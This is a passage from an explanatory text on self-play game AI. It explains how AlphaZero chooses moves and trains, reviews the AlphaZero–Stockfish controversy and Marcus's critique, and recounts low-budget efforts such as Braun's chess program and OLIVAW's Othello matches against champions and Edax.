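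Scheiermann and Konen later measured how much search improves an older kind of Othello learner. Their program used pattern tables over randomly chosen squares and trained by TD self-play for 250,000 games, which took 1.8 hours on one ordinary processor. Without search, it could not beat Edax at depth 2 or above. They then added MCTS after training, with 10,000 simulations per move, and the program beat Edax at depth 7. Each simulation runs from the current position to a new one, which the program evaluates. Search during play therefore accounts for much of the program's strength, but a program can learn useful values without searching during training. Boige and colleagues pursued value learning without tree search again in 2026.

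Using search during training as well helped only when Scheiermann and Konen ran enough training games. With a two-hour limit and 1,000 simulations per move, the program had time for only 1,200 training games and could not compete with Edax at any depth tested. With the full 250,000 games and 100 simulations per move, its win rate in 40 games against Edax at depth 8 rose from 34 to 66 per cent, but training took two and a half days instead of two hours.

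## AlphaZero learns chess, shogi and Go by self-play in 2017

DeepMind developed AlphaZero from a series of Go programs. The first AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015, and a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. Both learned to predict the moves of human experts before they improved through self-play. A third version, AlphaGo Master, also began by learning from human games, and it won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017.

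Later that year, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained without human games. It started from random play and, after three days of training, won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. In December, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which used nearly the same algorithm for chess and shogi as well as Go.

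### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero has a single neural network, *f*, with adjustable weights θ. For a position *s*, the network computes

(**p**, *v*) = *f*_θ(*s*),

where **p** is the policy and *v* is the value for the player to move. The weights start out random, so at first both outputs are worthless.

For chess, the network's input is a stack of 119 eight-by-eight grids. Fourteen grids describe each of the last eight positions, with 12 showing where each side's pieces of each type are and two recording repetitions. The other seven grids record castling rights, move counts and the side to move. The network outputs a probability for each of 4,672 conceivable moves, and the program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and scales up the rest. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *AlphaZero*, the network has one convolutional layer followed by 19 blocks of two layers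 each, with 256 small pattern detectors per layer.

Before each move, MCTS builds a tree of possible continuations. In training it runs 800 simulations per move. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The network evaluates this new position once, estimating its value and giving a probability for each possible move. The program then includes the value in the running average for each move along the path, reversing the sign at every level because a position that is good for one player is equally bad for the other. Older Go programs instead judged new positions by playing fast, partly random games to the end.

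At each position on the way down, the simulation follows the move with the highest score:

score = Q + *c*P√N / (1 + *n*)

- Q is the average value of all simulations that have gone through this move so far.
- P is the move's prior, which is the probability the network gave it before any search.
- *n* is the number of times simulations have taken this move.
- N is the total number of visits to all moves from this position.
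- *c* is a constant that sets how much the search explores.

Q favours moves that have done well. The other term favours moves with a high prior and few visits, and it shrinks each time the search tries the move.

Suppose there are three legal moves, the search has made 16 visits, and *c* = 2. The factor *c*√N is then 2 × 4 = 8.

| Move | P | *n* | Q | Exploration term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
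| A | 0.6 | 10 | 0.10 | 8 × 0.6 / 11 = 0.44 | 0.54 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 0.20 | 8 × 0.3 / 6 = 0.40 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.30 | 8 × 0.1 / 2 = 0.40 | 0.10 |

The next simulation therefore takes move B, even though the network gave A twice the probability. If it ends in a position worth −0.40 to the player choosing between A and B, B's average falls from 0.20 to (5 × 0.20 − 0.40) / 6 = 0.10. B's new score is 0.45 and A's is 0.55, so the simulation after that takes A.

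If the average values of A, B and C instead stayed at 0.10, 0.20 and −0.30 throughout the search, then after 800 simulations A would have about 32 per cent of the visits, B 67 per cent and C 1 per cent. The network initially assigned them probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, so the search would have reversed the order of the top two moves. The network learns from these visit shares.

In a match, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits. This is safer than playing the move with the highest average, since one mistaken evaluation can give a rarely visited move a high average.

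### From self-play games to a better network

In training games AlphaZero chooses each move at random in proportion to its visits, so in the example it would play A about a third of the time. It also adds noise to the priors at the start of each search. In AlphaGo Zero the noisy prior was 0.75*p* + 0.25η, where *p* is the network's probability and η is a random number, with the η values for all legal moves adding up to 1. A move with a probability of only 0.01 that draws η = 0.4 gets a prior of about 0.11, which is enough for the search to explore it properly. These two sources of randomness lead the program into a wider range of positions, as dice did for TD-Gammon.

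When the game ends, the program stores three things for every position in it: the position *s*, the visit shares **π** from the search, and the result *z*. The result is +1 if the player to move went on to win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖θ‖².

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities **p** match the search's visit shares **π**. The dot means multiplying each share by the logarithm of the network's probability for the same move and adding up the products. In the last term, ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the weights, and *c* is a small constant (0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero) unrelated to the one in the search rule. This term keeps the weights small, which discourages the network from memorising its examples.

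For the position above, suppose the network's value was 0.2 and the player to move eventually won. The value error is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. With visit shares of 0.32, 0.67 and 0.01 for A, B and C, the policy term is

−(0.32 log 0.6 + 0.67 log 0.3 + 0.01 log 0.1) ≈ 0.99.

If the network's probabilities matched the visit shares exactly, this term would be 0.68, its minimum. Training changes each weight slightly to reduce the total, so the value rises and probability moves from A to B. One training step does this for 4,096 stored positions at once. New games then use the updated network, and the cycle repeats.

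AlphaZero is simpler than AlphaGo Zero in several ways. AlphaGo Zero tested each new network in 400 games against the best one so far and used it for self-play only if it won more than 55 per cent, whereas AlphaZero always uses its latest network. AlphaGo Zero also made eight training examples from every position by rotating and reflecting the board, which AlphaZero doesn't do because chess and shogi lack those symmetries. AlphaZero uses the same settings for all three games, except that it scales the exploration noise to the usual number of legal moves in each. The later version of the work also varied the learning-rate schedule between games.

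### Why the loop can improve itself, and when it need not

The loop works because search improves on the network's own choices. After 40 days of training, the final AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating in Go of 5,185 with five seconds of search per move, and 3,055 when it played the network's most probable move without searching. On this scale, a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75 per cent of games. Training teaches the network to give immediately some of the answers that previously took 1,600 simulations, and the next search starts from the improved network.

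AlphaZero keeps its value estimates tied to real games by comparing every position directly with the stored final result, whereas TD learning mostly adjusts one estimate towards another. A late blunder can therefore give the wrong label to all the good positions before it, but over millions of games such errors partly cancel out.

MCTS averages the evaluations of many positions, which also helps with errors in them. Alpha-beta search picks the best line for each side, so a single badly overrated position can determine the value of the whole tree. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging is why MCTS works well with a neural network, whose mistakes can be large and hard to predict. Before AlphaZero, chess programs based on MCTS had been much weaker than those using alpha-beta search.

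Self-play also gave better results than imitation. DeepMind trained a network of the same design on human Go games. That network predicted expert moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero's, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training (Silver and colleagues). Liskowski and colleagues' Othello network had shown the same limits of imitation.

None of this guarantees improvement. Suppose a position has ten legal moves, the best has a prior of 0.02, and all the evaluations so far are zero. The search rule spreads its visits roughly according to the priors and first tries the best move after 40 to 50 simulations. If the search runs only ten simulations, the move gets no visits, so its target is zero and training makes the network even less likely to try it next time. *Policy-Based Self-Competition for Planning Problems* (2023) warns that AlphaZero may perform poorly when the search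 doesn't visit every move at the root, and *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) notes that small simulation budgets don't guarantee a better policy. A later variant, Gumbel AlphaZero, guarantees a better policy if its value estimates are correct, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls unusual among MCTS methods.

In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) tried to save computing time by predicting which positions needed less search. More than a third of positions received about 36 per cent of the normal search budget on average, and almost 9 per cent received an eighth. For the computing time used, the share of search visits each move received came closer to that of a very deep search. But the networks trained on these shares were 60 to 100 Elo points weaker than comparable ones trained with a uniform budget. Braun's explanation is that the reduced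 searches mostly repeated the network's existing predictions.

Poor exploration can also stop progress even with a large budget, because self-play may never expose a mistake that both sides share. The noise makes the program try unusual moves, but refuting an error may take several of them in a row. AlphaGo Zero learned ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn almost immediately, much later in its training than many subtler ideas.

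### Results in 2017 and 2018

DeepMind published AlphaZero's results twice, with different matches and partly different training. The full version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, appeared in *Science* in December 2018. Stockfish had won the top computer chess championship in 2016, and Elmo had won the computer shogi championship in 2017. Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are chips designed for neural networks.

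| | 2017 preprint | 2018 *Science* paper |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps per game | 700,000 | 700,000 |
| Chips generating self-play games | 5,000 first-generation TPUs | 5,000 first-generation TPUs |
| Chips training the network | 64 second-generation TPUs | 16 second-generation TPUs |
| Training time for chess, shogi and Go | 9 hours, 12 hours, 34 hours | 9 hours, 12 hours, 13 days |
| Time allowed in matches | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game plus 15 seconds per move |
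| Chess against Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| Shogi against Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | 91.2% wins |
| Go against AlphaGo Zero | 60 wins, 40 losses | 61% wins |

In the preprint, training took 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi and 21 million of Go. AlphaZero took four hours to overtake Stockfish, less than two to overtake Elmo, and eight to overtake the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee. In the 2018 runs, the times for chess and shogi were about the same as in the preprint, but Go took 30 hours. DeepMind repeated the training several times and got similar results.

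AlphaZero searched far fewer positions than its opponents. In the 2018 chess match it examined about 60,000 a second, compared with 60 million for Stockfish. It still beat Stockfish when given a tenth as much thinking time, and it won 46 per cent of its shogi games against Elmo with a hundredth as much. Even Logistello had searched faster on its 1997 PC, but each of AlphaZero's evaluations took much more computation and was much better.

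AlphaZero is unlikely to have won these matches by repeating one winning line, because the openings varied. In the preprint, DeepMind added 100-game matches from each of the 12 most popular human openings, and AlphaZero beat Stockfish from all of them. For the *Science* paper, DeepMind also used the openings from the 2016 computer championship and tested AlphaZero against a version of Stockfish with a strong opening book. In the match against the book, AlphaZero chose some of its opening moves at random to avoid repeating games. It lost some games as a result but still won the match.

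No human played in any of these matches, so the claim of superhuman play depends on the strength of the opposing programs. Norelli and Panconesi make the same kind of argument with Edax, but it is much stronger here because the opponents had better records. Chess programs had been ahead of the world champion for two decades, shogi programs had recently beaten human champions, and AlphaGo Zero had won 100–0 against the program that beat Lee. AlphaZero was not a perfect player, since it lost six games to Stockfish.

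The Go result is weaker evidence of AlphaZero's strength than it looks, because its opponent was the three-day AlphaGo Zero, not the 40-day version that had beaten AlphaGo Master 89–11. The match does show that DeepMind could remove the rotated and reflected examples, a trick specific to games like Go, without making the program weaker than one trained for the same number of steps.

### What the method needs from a game

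Silver and colleagues wrote that AlphaGo Zero's approach applied most directly to zero-sum games of perfect information. *AlphaZero*, DeepMind's announcement of the 2018 results (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), went further and suggested that the program might be able to master any perfect-information game. Five features of a game matter most, and Othello has all of them.

The program must know the rules. Each simulation uses them to list the legal moves, produce the next position and recognise the end of the game. Othello's rules are short and easy to program exactly. (DeepMind's later program MuZero learned to predict the effects of moves for itself, but Othello hardly requires this.)

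AlphaZero's method requires that both players can see the full state of the game. In poker, the right move depends on cards the player can't see, so one visible situation can have many different values, and a search tree like AlphaZero's has no single position to start from. In Othello, the discs and the side to move describe the situation completely. A chess position also includes castling rights and earlier repetitions, which affect what players may do. This is partly why AlphaZero used 119 input grids for chess, while Liskowski and colleagues needed only two for Othello.

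The game must also have two players with opposite interests, because reversing the sign of a value from one level of the tree to the next makes sense only if one side's gain is the other's loss. This isn't true of games with alliances, such as Diplomacy. Othello players sometimes have to pass, but a program can treat a pass as a move, so the signs still alternate correctly.

Each game must end with a clear result, since the outcome *z* is the only outside information about who played well. DeepMind stopped chess and shogi games that exceeded a maximum length and counted them as draws. Othello needs no such limit because the board fills up and the final disc count always gives a clear result.

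Finally, simulations must be fast, because the method needs so many of them. At 800 simulations per move, a 60-move Othello game takes 48,000 simulations, and a million games would take 48 billion. That is possible when making a move means flipping a few discs in a computer's memory, but it would be impractical if every simulation required a physical experiment. The network's evaluations take up most of the computing time. Scheiermann and Konen found that searching during training is slow on an ordinary computer even without a large network.

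Othello also has some advantages over chess. Its rules are the same in every direction, so a program can turn each position into eight examples, as AlphaGo Zero did. It has about ten legal moves per turn, compared with 35 in chess, so 800 simulations cover the alternatives more thoroughly. Flips that run across the whole board are not a serious problem for AlphaZero's network. Each convolutional layer connects only neighbouring squares, but seven layers are enough to link opposite corners, and the network has 39 in its main body.

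The method probably suits Othello least in the endgame, since conventional programs play it by exact calculation. AlphaZero's search averages its evaluations and doesn't prove the outcome, so it can miss the only winning move in a position that Edax would solve. A designer can add an exact endgame search, but the program then no longer relies on self-play alone.

### The Stockfish match

Chess players and programmers immediately questioned the 2017 match. In *AlphaZero Chess*, Doggers published a comment by Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, who thought the result was not particularly meaningful. Stockfish is designed to spend extra time at critical moments, but the match fixed its time at one minute per move. The version used was a year old, and it ran with more parallel search threads than anyone had properly tested and far too little memory for storing positions it had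 already analysed. Romstad expected many more draws under normal conditions.

The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura objected that AlphaZero was basically using a Google supercomputer while Stockfish ran on something like a laptop. This confuses the hardware used for training with the hardware used in the match. The 5,000 TPUs generated training games, but AlphaZero played the match on one machine with four TPUs. Stockfish ran on 64 threads, more than a typical laptop has.

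DeepMind responded with another match in 2018. Stockfish ran 44 threads on 44 processor cores and had 32 gigabytes of memory for stored positions, up from one gigabyte. It could also look up exact results for endings with up to six pieces and manage its own time. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six. It also beat a newer development version of Stockfish by a large margin.

Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72 to 84 per cent. ChessBase's *Inside the (deep) mind of AlphaZero* described the new result as roughly the same as the old one and put AlphaZero's performance 104 Elo points above Stockfish's. The published totals suggest a smaller lead of about 52 points, since AlphaZero scored 57.5 per cent in the second match, counting draws as half. Its 64 per cent in the first match corresponds to a lead of about 100 points. So the poor conditions may have accounted for roughly half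 of the original margin, but they don't explain the victory.

Equal hardware is hard to define for this match because Stockfish was designed for ordinary processors and could not use TPUs, while AlphaZero would have been far too slow without them or something similar. Romstad called the match a comparison of "apples to orangutans". The problem has little bearing on whether self-play can produce superhuman chess, since Stockfish was far stronger than any human even with bad settings, but it matters a lot when comparing how well the two methods play for the same money.

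Romstad also complained that the famous "four hours" of learning was highly misleading. Four hours on 5,000 TPUs is 20,000 TPU-hours, or more than two years on a single TPU. The full nine-hour chess run would have taken about five years on one TPU. Daylen Yang, a Stockfish contributor, made the same point in Scientific American's *"Superhuman" AI Triumphs Playing the Toughest Board Games*, saying that AlphaZero could learn chess knowledge automatically, at least with Google's 5,000 TPUs.

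### Marcus on what DeepMind built in

Both of DeepMind's 2017 papers described the learning as *tabula rasa*, or starting from a blank slate. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, disputes this in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He points out that programmers supplied the rules, the layout of the board and the tree search, none of which AlphaZero learned. People also chose the convolutional layers, which build in the assumption that a pattern means much the same thing wherever it appears on the board. The AlphaGo Zero team included Fan Hui and many people who had worked on the earlier AlphaGo.

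Marcus compares this with DeepMind's earlier program for Atari video games, which received only the screen, the score and the possible joystick movements, and had no tree search. He suspects that DeepMind tried that program on Go and it failed, though he has no direct evidence. He concludes that AlphaGo's success shows the value of building in the right things, which is nearly the opposite of DeepMind's interpretation.

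DeepMind's preprint openly lists the knowledge AlphaZero received, including the rules, the grid structure, the typical number of legal moves and the maximum length of a game. The tree search is the same for all three games, so it contains no strategy specific to any of them. Some other choices seem to have mattered little. When Silver and colleagues replaced the board-shaped output for chess and shogi moves with a plain list, training was slightly slower but the final strength was almost identical.

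Other evidence supports Marcus. When DeepMind trained different network designs on the same AlphaGo Zero games, switching to a newer kind of convolutional network raised the program's rating by more than 600 Elo points, and combining the policy and value networks added about 600 more. Removing the search lowered the rating by over 2,000 points. A general learning rule without suitable structure would evidently have done much worse.

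The two sides disagree less about the facts than about the words. "Zero knowledge" is accurate if it means that no one told AlphaZero which moves or positions were good, but not if it means that the program started with nothing. Logistello, by contrast, used patterns that Buro selected by hand. Marcus accepts that AlphaZero's mechanisms may well be enough for superhuman play in deterministic two-player games with full information and opposite interests, such as Othello. He questions whether success in these games is evidence about harder problems, where rules are unknown and simulation is impossible, and another superhuman board-game program would not settle that question.

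### Self-play chess on eight GPUs

By 2026 a single researcher, Braun, could train a strong self-taught chess program in two and a half days on one machine with eight graphics processors (GPUs). The program started from random weights and learned from 3.25 million games, about 7 per cent of the number in AlphaZero's chess run. Those games took an estimated 100 billion simulations.

Braun tested the finished program against Stockfish 13, which searched a fixed number of positions per move. Each match had 100 games, with the program playing each of 50 openings as both White and Black.

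| Simulations per move | Estimated Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None (the network's policy alone) | 1,658 |
| 100 | 2,456 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 |

The largest search takes an estimated five seconds or less per move. At that setting, the program scored 53 per cent against Stockfish searching 200,000 positions, with 25 wins, 56 draws and 19 losses. The ratings depend on a published calibration of Stockfish at such limits, so they aren't directly comparable with human ratings, the highest ever being Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. They make superhuman strength likely, but they don't show that the program is as strong as AlphaZero, which played a Stockfish searching 60 million positions a second.

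The savings came from many small improvements. Training began with a small, fast network and moved to a larger one once progress slowed. The search budget rose from 300 to 800 simulations as the program improved. Most of the network's arithmetic used eight-bit integers, which GPUs process quickly. About half the games started from positions in earlier games where the search had found an interesting move that the program had not played, and the others usually began with a few random moves.

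Eight GPUs running for 60 hours is 480 GPU-hours, which would cost about $960 at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. AlphaZero's chess games alone took 45,000 TPU-hours, although the chips are too different for the ratio to mean much. Braun's figure covers only the final run, which followed a long series of experiments, many of them unsuccessful, to find settings that worked.

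## OLIVAW applies the method to Othello on free hardware

People who wanted to try AlphaZero's method without a company's computers often began with Othello on a six-by-six board, where players fill 32 squares instead of the standard board's 60. Conventional search had solved this smaller game by 1993, using two weeks of computing time and about 40 billion positions, according to *Perfect play in 6x6 Othello from two alternative starting positions*. Scheiermann and Konen report that a free Python version of AlphaZero's method from 2017 still needed three days on a cloud machine with a GPU to learn it. Wang, Emmerich and colleagues (2019), in *Hyper-Parameter Sweep on AlphaZero General*, used the small board to test which of the program's settings matter. They varied twelve settings one at a time, starting from a default of 100 rounds of 50 games with 100 simulations per move. Doubling the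 games per round brought no clear improvement. When they ran 150 rounds instead of 100, the training error rose for a while and then returned to its old level. They trained only one network per setting, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The small board remains popular for teaching, and *Learning to Play* uses it in its first exercise on self-play.

None of this showed that the method could produce a strong player on the full board. Antonio Norelli and Alessandro Panconesi of Sapienza University in Rome tried to build one in 2018 and called it OLIVAW, after a robot in Isaac Asimov's novels. DeepMind had shown that self-play works with thousands of chips, but nobody knew how well it would work with very few.

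### A smaller AlphaGo Zero

OLIVAW closely follows AlphaGo Zero but uses a smaller network. It has 10 residual blocks, each containing two convolutional layers, while the largest AlphaGo Zero had 39 blocks. Its input is two eight-by-eight grids, one for each side's discs. The program swaps the colours whenever Black is to play, so the network always evaluates the board as White and doesn't need a grid for the side to move. The policy has 65 entries, one for each square and one for passing.

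Training ran for 30 days and produced 20 generations, each a network that had convincingly beaten its predecessor in a 40-game match. Each generation played about 2,500 games against itself, for a total of about 50,000. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its three-day run.

Norelli and Panconesi also reduced the amount of search. OLIVAW used 100 simulations per move for the first four generations, 200 up to the eleventh and 400 after that, while AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 throughout. They wanted to get past the weak early generations quickly, when even a shallow search picks better moves than the network alone. At 60 moves per game, this schedule totals roughly 800 million simulations, less than 1 per cent of the number in Braun's chess run.

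*Artificial Scientific Discovery* (Norelli, 2023), a doctoral thesis with a chapter on OLIVAW, cites Wang and colleagues in support of the low early budgets. Their study came out in March 2019, after OLIVAW's last match, so it supports the decision in hindsight.

With so few games, OLIVAW had to learn more from each one. Every training phase sampled 16.4 million positions, at first from the last two generations and later from the last five. Five generations contained only about 1.5 million stored positions, so the program used each position around ten times per phase. AlphaGo Zero sampled about 2 million positions from its latest 500,000 games and left out most of the positions in those games.

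### Positions that nobody played

AlphaGo Zero trains only on positions that occur in a game, although its search visits many others, some of them dozens of times. OLIVAW's main change to the method is to train on the most visited of these as well. It adjusts the minimum number of visits so that the training set is about twice as large as it would otherwise be. This needs no extra simulations, because the search has already visited the added positions. Norelli and Panconesi took the idea broadly from a Connect Four project by Young, Prasad and Abrams (2018).

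OLIVAW doesn't play on from the extra positions, so they have no final result. It trains its value on their search value instead, which is the average of the evaluations below that position in the tree. Positions from the game itself keep the final result as their label.

The two labels can be wrong in different ways. Suppose a position is theoretically a win, but the program plays so badly that it wins only 70 per cent of games from there. The final result will correctly label the position +1 in those games and wrongly label it −1 in the other 30 per cent. If both sides make several more mistakes, the label of an early position is nearly random. AlphaGo Zero played enough games for these errors to average out, but OLIVAW played only about a hundredth as many.

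A search of the same position might return +0.15 every time, and a blunder 20 moves later can't change that label. The label is still too low, because the winning advantage only appears beyond the search's depth. More games do not help much with this error, since the evaluations come from the network being trained. If the network misjudges a type of position, the search value may repeat the mistake, as in TD learning.

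Mixing the two labels is a sensible compromise, but Norelli and Panconesi never measured how much it helped. They trained OLIVAW only once. Norelli writes that repeating the run without each change in turn, or tuning the settings for the full board, would have taken too much computation. OLIVAW's results therefore reflect all the changes together, and a second run might have produced a somewhat stronger or weaker player.

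OLIVAW adapts one setting, the exploration noise, to Othello. In AlphaGo Zero, this noise falls mostly on one or a few of the many legal moves in a Go position. OLIVAW spreads it more evenly when there are few legal moves, as there usually are in Othello.

### Nineteen Google accounts

Norelli and Panconesi developed, trained and tested OLIVAW on Colaboratory, a free Google service that runs Python programs in a web browser. They needed only a laptop of their own. Each session had a two-thread processor and one Nvidia K80, a GPU from 2014.

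Generating games took most of the computing time. Each game took 6 to 30 seconds, depending on the number of simulations. Separate sessions could play games at the same time and save them to shared storage, and nineteen people contributed sessions from their Google accounts, some by smartphone. The training phases ran on Google's TPUs, which were also free, and took about an hour and a half each.

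Even if every game had taken the full 30 seconds, 50,000 games would have needed only 420 GPU-hours. That is close to the 480 GPU-hours of Braun's chess run, but on much slower chips. The project was free for the researchers because Google paid for the hardware. Renting it for the self-play games would have cost about $210, at an assumed price of 50 cents per GPU-hour.

### Games against people

While OLIVAW was training, Norelli and Panconesi entered four of its generations anonymously on OthelloQuest, a website that many top players use. Each game lasted five minutes, and OLIVAW used 400 simulations per move. Its ratings over the last 50 games of each generation were:

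| Generation | OthelloQuest performance rating |
|---|---|
| 8 | 1,557 |
| 12 | 1,687 |
| 16 | 2,074 |
| 20 | 2,100 |

The improvement up to generation 16 is far too large to be chance. The last 26 points could be chance, because a rating from 50 games is uncertain by about 50 points in either direction. The opponents were also playing fast, and Norelli describes them only as presumably human.

OLIVAW's first serious opponent was Alessandro Di Mattei, Italian champion and one of the top 150 players in the world. He played two informal matches against it in Rome, on 27 November and 4 December 2018. The text of the thesis describes both as best of five, but its table of games lists the second as best of seven. The table must be right, because OLIVAW won that match 4–0, and a best-of-five match would have ended after three wins.

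| Match | OLIVAW's generation | Scores in discs, OLIVAW first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 November | 14 | 32–32, 32–32, 21–43, 36–28, 31–33 | Lost 2–3, counting draws as half |
| 4 December | 18 | 37–27, 40–24, 37–27, 45–19 | Won 4–0 |

If a single disc had finished the other way up in the last game of the first match, both the game and the match would have been drawn. Norelli and Panconesi reviewed the games and found that OLIVAW had lost winning positions in the final moves.

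OLIVAW's training had given it little practice at endings. To save time, OLIVAW, like AlphaGo Zero, resigned most of its training games once the estimated value of its position fell below a threshold. It set the threshold by playing some games to the end, at first 10 per cent of them, and checking that fewer than 5 per cent of the resignations would have given up a win. Resigning early does little harm in Go, because strong human players resign too. But Othello players normally fill the board, and the last few moves can flip enough discs to change the winner. After the match, OLIVAW played all its training games to the end.

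The next match went much better, but the new rule may not be the only reason, since generation 18 also had about 10,000 more games of training, a fifth of the whole run. Four wins in a row are fairly good evidence that generation 18 was stronger than Di Mattei, because a player of equal strength would do this once in 16 matches, ignoring draws.

### The match with Borassi

Michele Borassi, a former world champion, accepted a challenge to play OLIVAW on 19 January 2019. He ranked in the top 50 and had finished in the top five at the 2018 world championship. The match was open to the public and streamed online. OLIVAW, now at generation 20, used 1,000 simulations per move.

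OLIVAW won the first game 35–29 with Black and lost the second by the same score with White. In the deciding game, Borassi had Black again and repeated the opening from the second game. The two games were identical for 17 moves, until OLIVAW chose a different reply and went on to lose 47–17.

Despite that one-sided score, OLIVAW's estimates favored it to win the game until Borassi played c1 on move 43. Norelli calls this move highly counter-intuitive and the only one that avoided defeat. Borassi spent more than a third of his time on it, and OLIVAW's estimate of its chances then collapsed.

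Only 18 squares were empty then, few enough for a conventional program to calculate the result and find c1 easily. OLIVAW's network evaluated the position wrongly, and 1,000 simulations were not enough to correct the error. More practice at endings had evidently not replaced exact calculation. An endgame solver would have detected the threat before c1 was played, though perhaps too late to save the game.

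The repeated opening also makes the match weaker evidence than three independent games would be. Borassi learned something from the second game and used it in the third, while OLIVAW's network stayed the same. This is fair between humans, who can both adapt, but a fixed program may do worse as a match goes on.

### The tournament with Edax

Norelli and Panconesi then had generation 20 play Edax at four search depths. They also varied OLIVAW's search, from 400 to 10,000 positions per move. All eight versions met one another in ten-game series that began with random, roughly balanced openings. These are OLIVAW's scores against Edax, with a draw as half a point:

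| OLIVAW's positions per move | Edax depth 4 | Edax depth 6 | Edax depth 8 | Edax depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 10–0 | 9–1 | 3.5–6.5 | 1–9 |
| 1,000 | 10–0 | 9–1 | 5.5–4.5 | 3–7 |
| 2,500 | 10–0 | 8–2 | 7.5–2.5 | 4–6 |
| 10,000 | 10–0 | 10–0 | 7–3 | 4.5–5.5 |

OLIVAW's results are far better than those of the expert-trained network of Liskowski and colleagues, which, playing without any search, scored only 10 per cent against Edax at depth 5. But Scheiermann and Konen overstate OLIVAW's strength when they say it can defeat Edax "up to level 10". It won individual games at that depth, but all four versions lost their series.

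The largest version nevertheless finished first overall, two points ahead of Edax at depth 10, because it did better against OLIVAW's weaker versions. It beat the 400- and 1,000-position versions 10–0 each, while Edax beat them 9–1 and 7–3. That gave OLIVAW a four-point advantage, twice its final lead. Two programs with the same network share many misjudgments, and the one that searches more can exploit them consistently. The ten games between OLIVAW and Edax are a better guide to which was stronger, although they are too few to settle it.

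OLIVAW examined far fewer positions than Edax. For Edax at depth 10, the thesis gives an average of 2 million positions per move in the text and a maximum of about 8.3 million in the final standings. Based on the average, Edax examined 200 times as many positions as the largest version of OLIVAW and 2,000 times as many as the version that played Borassi.

Norelli and Panconesi compared the programs by number of positions rather than by time, because the two run on different hardware and are written in different programming languages. But the number of positions doesn't measure computation well either. If OLIVAW's layers are as wide as AlphaGo Zero's, with 256 pattern detectors each, evaluating one position takes about 750 million multiplications. A Logistello-style evaluation takes about 50 table look-ups, so the 2 million evaluations Edax makes for a move at depth 10 take about 100 million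 look-ups. By this estimate, OLIVAW does more arithmetic to evaluate one position than Edax does to evaluate all 2 million, so although OLIVAW searches more selectively, it doesn't use less computation.

### Would more search have made it superhuman?

Norelli and Panconesi concluded that OLIVAW had reached world-class level but was "not yet superhuman". Calling it world-class is reasonable, because generations 18 and 20 won five of their seven games against Di Mattei and Borassi, and the largest version nearly matched a program that strong players rate at least as highly as the best humans. "Not yet superhuman" is correct for the version that played Borassi, since there is no evidence that it would reliably beat the best players. Even a 2–1 win would not have changed this, because the match was short and Borassi was not then the world's best player.

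The version Borassi faced was also far from the strongest available. It finished fifth of eight in the tournament and lost all ten games to the 10,000-position version. The time limit did not require such a small search. At 400 simulations per move, a 60-move training game took about 30 seconds, or 800 simulations a second. At that speed, 10,000 simulations would have taken about 12 seconds, and OLIVAW's 30 moves would have used six of its 30 minutes. Norelli and Panconesi kept the search small because they thought a superhuman result would be interesting only with cheap training and few simulations per move.

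It is hard to say whether the larger search would have beaten Borassi. Against Edax at depth 10, OLIVAW's score rose from 1 to 3, 4 and 4.5 points as its search grew 25-fold. More search evidently helped, but by less each time. Going from 2,500 positions to 10,000 added half a point against depth 10 but lost half a point against depth 8, and the two versions drew 5–5 when they played each other. If this pattern is real, the network's errors were becoming the main limit, and OLIVAW needed more training rather than more search.

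Ten games are too few to establish the pattern. A score of 4.5 out of 10 is consistent with a true scoring rate from about 20 to 73 per cent, so the largest version could have been much weaker than Edax at depth 10 or clearly stronger. Distinguishing a true rate of 45 per cent from 50 per cent takes about 400 games. Norelli and Panconesi played longer series of 100 games against Edax, but only with the 1,000-position version.

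Edax could also have played much better, because the experimenters limited it to depth 10 and conventional engines normally search much deeper. Norelli and Panconesi considered raising both programs' search budgets until neither improved any further, which would have been a more informative contest, but they lacked the resources.

Norelli was also dissatisfied because the thesis aimed to build a machine that could make discoveries and explain them, but OLIVAW's knowledge of Othello "remains trapped in the weights of its neural network". Some of that knowledge can be recovered from the program's moves. Norelli and Panconesi mapped the squares where OLIVAW played its most important moves and found that early generations focused on the corners, as human beginners do, while later ones focused more on the centre.

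## MiniZero and its rivals compare self-play methods on Othello

Norelli and Panconesi trained OLIVAW only once, so they couldn't tell which parts of AlphaZero's method it needed. In *MiniZero*, Wu, Guei and colleagues (2023) used one program to compare four related training methods on standard Othello, nine-by-nine Go and Atari video games.

Each Othello run had 300 iterations. In every iteration the program played 2,000 games against itself and then took 200 training steps, each on 1,024 positions from its latest 40,000 games. A full run therefore included 600,000 games, 12 times as many as OLIVAW played, but used a smaller network, with three residual blocks instead of ten.

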